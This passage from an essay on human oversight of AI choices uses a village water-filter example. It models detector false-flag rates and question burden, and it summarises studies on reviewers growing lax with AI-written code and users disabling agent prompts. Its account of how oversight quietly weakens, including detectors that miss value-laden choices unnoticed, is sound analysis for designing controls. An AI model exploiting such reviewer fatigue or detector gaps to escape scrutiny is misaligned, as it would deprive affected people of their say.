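| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 90% | 8 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 189 | 48% | 16 hours |
| 5% | 495 | 585 | 15% | 49 hours |
| 10% | 990 | 1,080 | 8% | 90 hours |
| 20% | 1,980 | 2,070 | 4% | 173 hours |

The number of questions depends mostly on the false-flag rate, because choices that nobody cares about outnumber the others 99 to 1. Raising that rate by one percentage point adds 99 questions, or more than eight hours, while raising the share of value-laden choices caught by one point adds one question. At a 5% false-flag rate, a detector that caught all 100 value-laden choices would produce only 50 more questions than one that caught half of them. Accepting more missed choices therefore saves people very little time unless it also reduces the needless questions.

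These figures assume that one person can answer for everyone. If 20 households each considered all 585 questions, they would spend a total of 975 hours, not counting any time spent settling disagreements.

Needless questions are also much easier to measure than missed choices, because people notice pointless questions but nobody sees the ones the detector failed to ask. In the illustration, the detector leaves 9,415 choices unflagged, 10 of them value-laden. A random check of 500 unflagged choices would have only about a 42% chance of finding even one of the 10. A builder who responds to complaints about pointless questions could therefore make the detector miss more choices without realising it.

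### Whether people keep paying attention

The calculation also assumes that people consider the last question as carefully as the first. Recent evidence from code review suggests they may not. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 people who had each completed at least ten. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on particular parts of the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

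The proposed changes didn't get smaller over the period, so easier reviews probably don't explain the trend. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient with everyone. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving AI-written code as their workload grew.

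However, Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Developers updated the agents during the study, so the code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. In the separate results for each agent, the rise in approvals was statistically clear only for GitHub Copilot, which had by far the most reviewers. The study shows that people scrutinised the code less, but not that they let more faults through.

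Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that work on users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

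Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They cite Bainbridge (1983), who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when she has to take over. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. This suggests asking the village about bone char and alumina without mentioning which one the AI prefers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can decline long before a failure gets through, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that reviewers are still paying attention.

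Losing skill seems a greater danger for an engineer who reads the AI's choices than for a family answering questions about its own water, because the family needs no practice to know that it objects to cow bone. But the family could still get tired and agree to question 400 without reading it.

If fatigue matters, a detector that catches less may protect people better. Suppose the detector above catches 90 value-laden choices, but people facing 585 questions properly consider only 60% of those 90, or 54. A more selective detector catches 70 and wrongly flags 1% of the other choices, so people face 169 questions. If they properly consider 90% of the 70, that covers 63 choices in less than a third of the time. The attention figures are invented, but the example shows why a builder should measure how well people answer as well as how much the detector catches. She could occasionally include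 a choice that the village has already rejected and check whether anyone objects.

### Who decides what is routine?

The other way to reduce the burden is to stop asking people about most choices. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni make a case for this in scientific research. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI does science better than people. They still want people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean, even if an AI could predict those decisions perfectly. They compare this to an election. If an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

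Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation is demanding and that communities reserve it for important decisions. They would let AI make many routine choices as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals, can give reasons for the ones they adopt, and have real authority to reject the others. They want a named person to answer for each research question and conclusion, because nobody can observe whether a human really chose an option that an AI had ranked first.

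This seems a sensible response to Havstad and Brown's worry that scientists face too many choices to pass them all on. It would let the filter AI set its own error tolerances while the village decided how much fluoride to accept. But someone must first separate the routine choices from the rest, which is the detection problem again. Heidari and Mohseni would leave goals and uses to the people affected and methods to researchers. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry and that methods can involve value judgements. The choice of filter medium looks like a method under that division, so the upper village might never hear about it.

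If the AI decides what is routine, it needs a detector for the choices people would care about. If the builder decides, her judgement has the same gaps as a list written in advance. The villagers could decide for themselves by sorting kinds of choice instead of individual choices. Sorting 50 kinds at five minutes each would take about four hours. They might ask for a say in every material that touches drinking water and every location for a well, and leave simulation settings to the AI.

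Letting people name the kinds of choices they want a say in has an advantage over asking them to list objections, because they don't need to know the options in advance. A family that has never heard of bone char, a filter material made from animal bones, can still ask for a say in what touches its water, and an AI that knows only science can work out which materials do. The same approach would catch the well beside the graveyard, but it would also produce needless questions about pipes and washers. If 300 choices involved materials that touch the water, answering a question about each would take 25 hours at five minutes per question.

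The villagers can also misjudge which choices are routine. They would probably let the AI choose the simulation software. Until they drank the water, they might not find out that the software leaves out the metal that makes it bitter.
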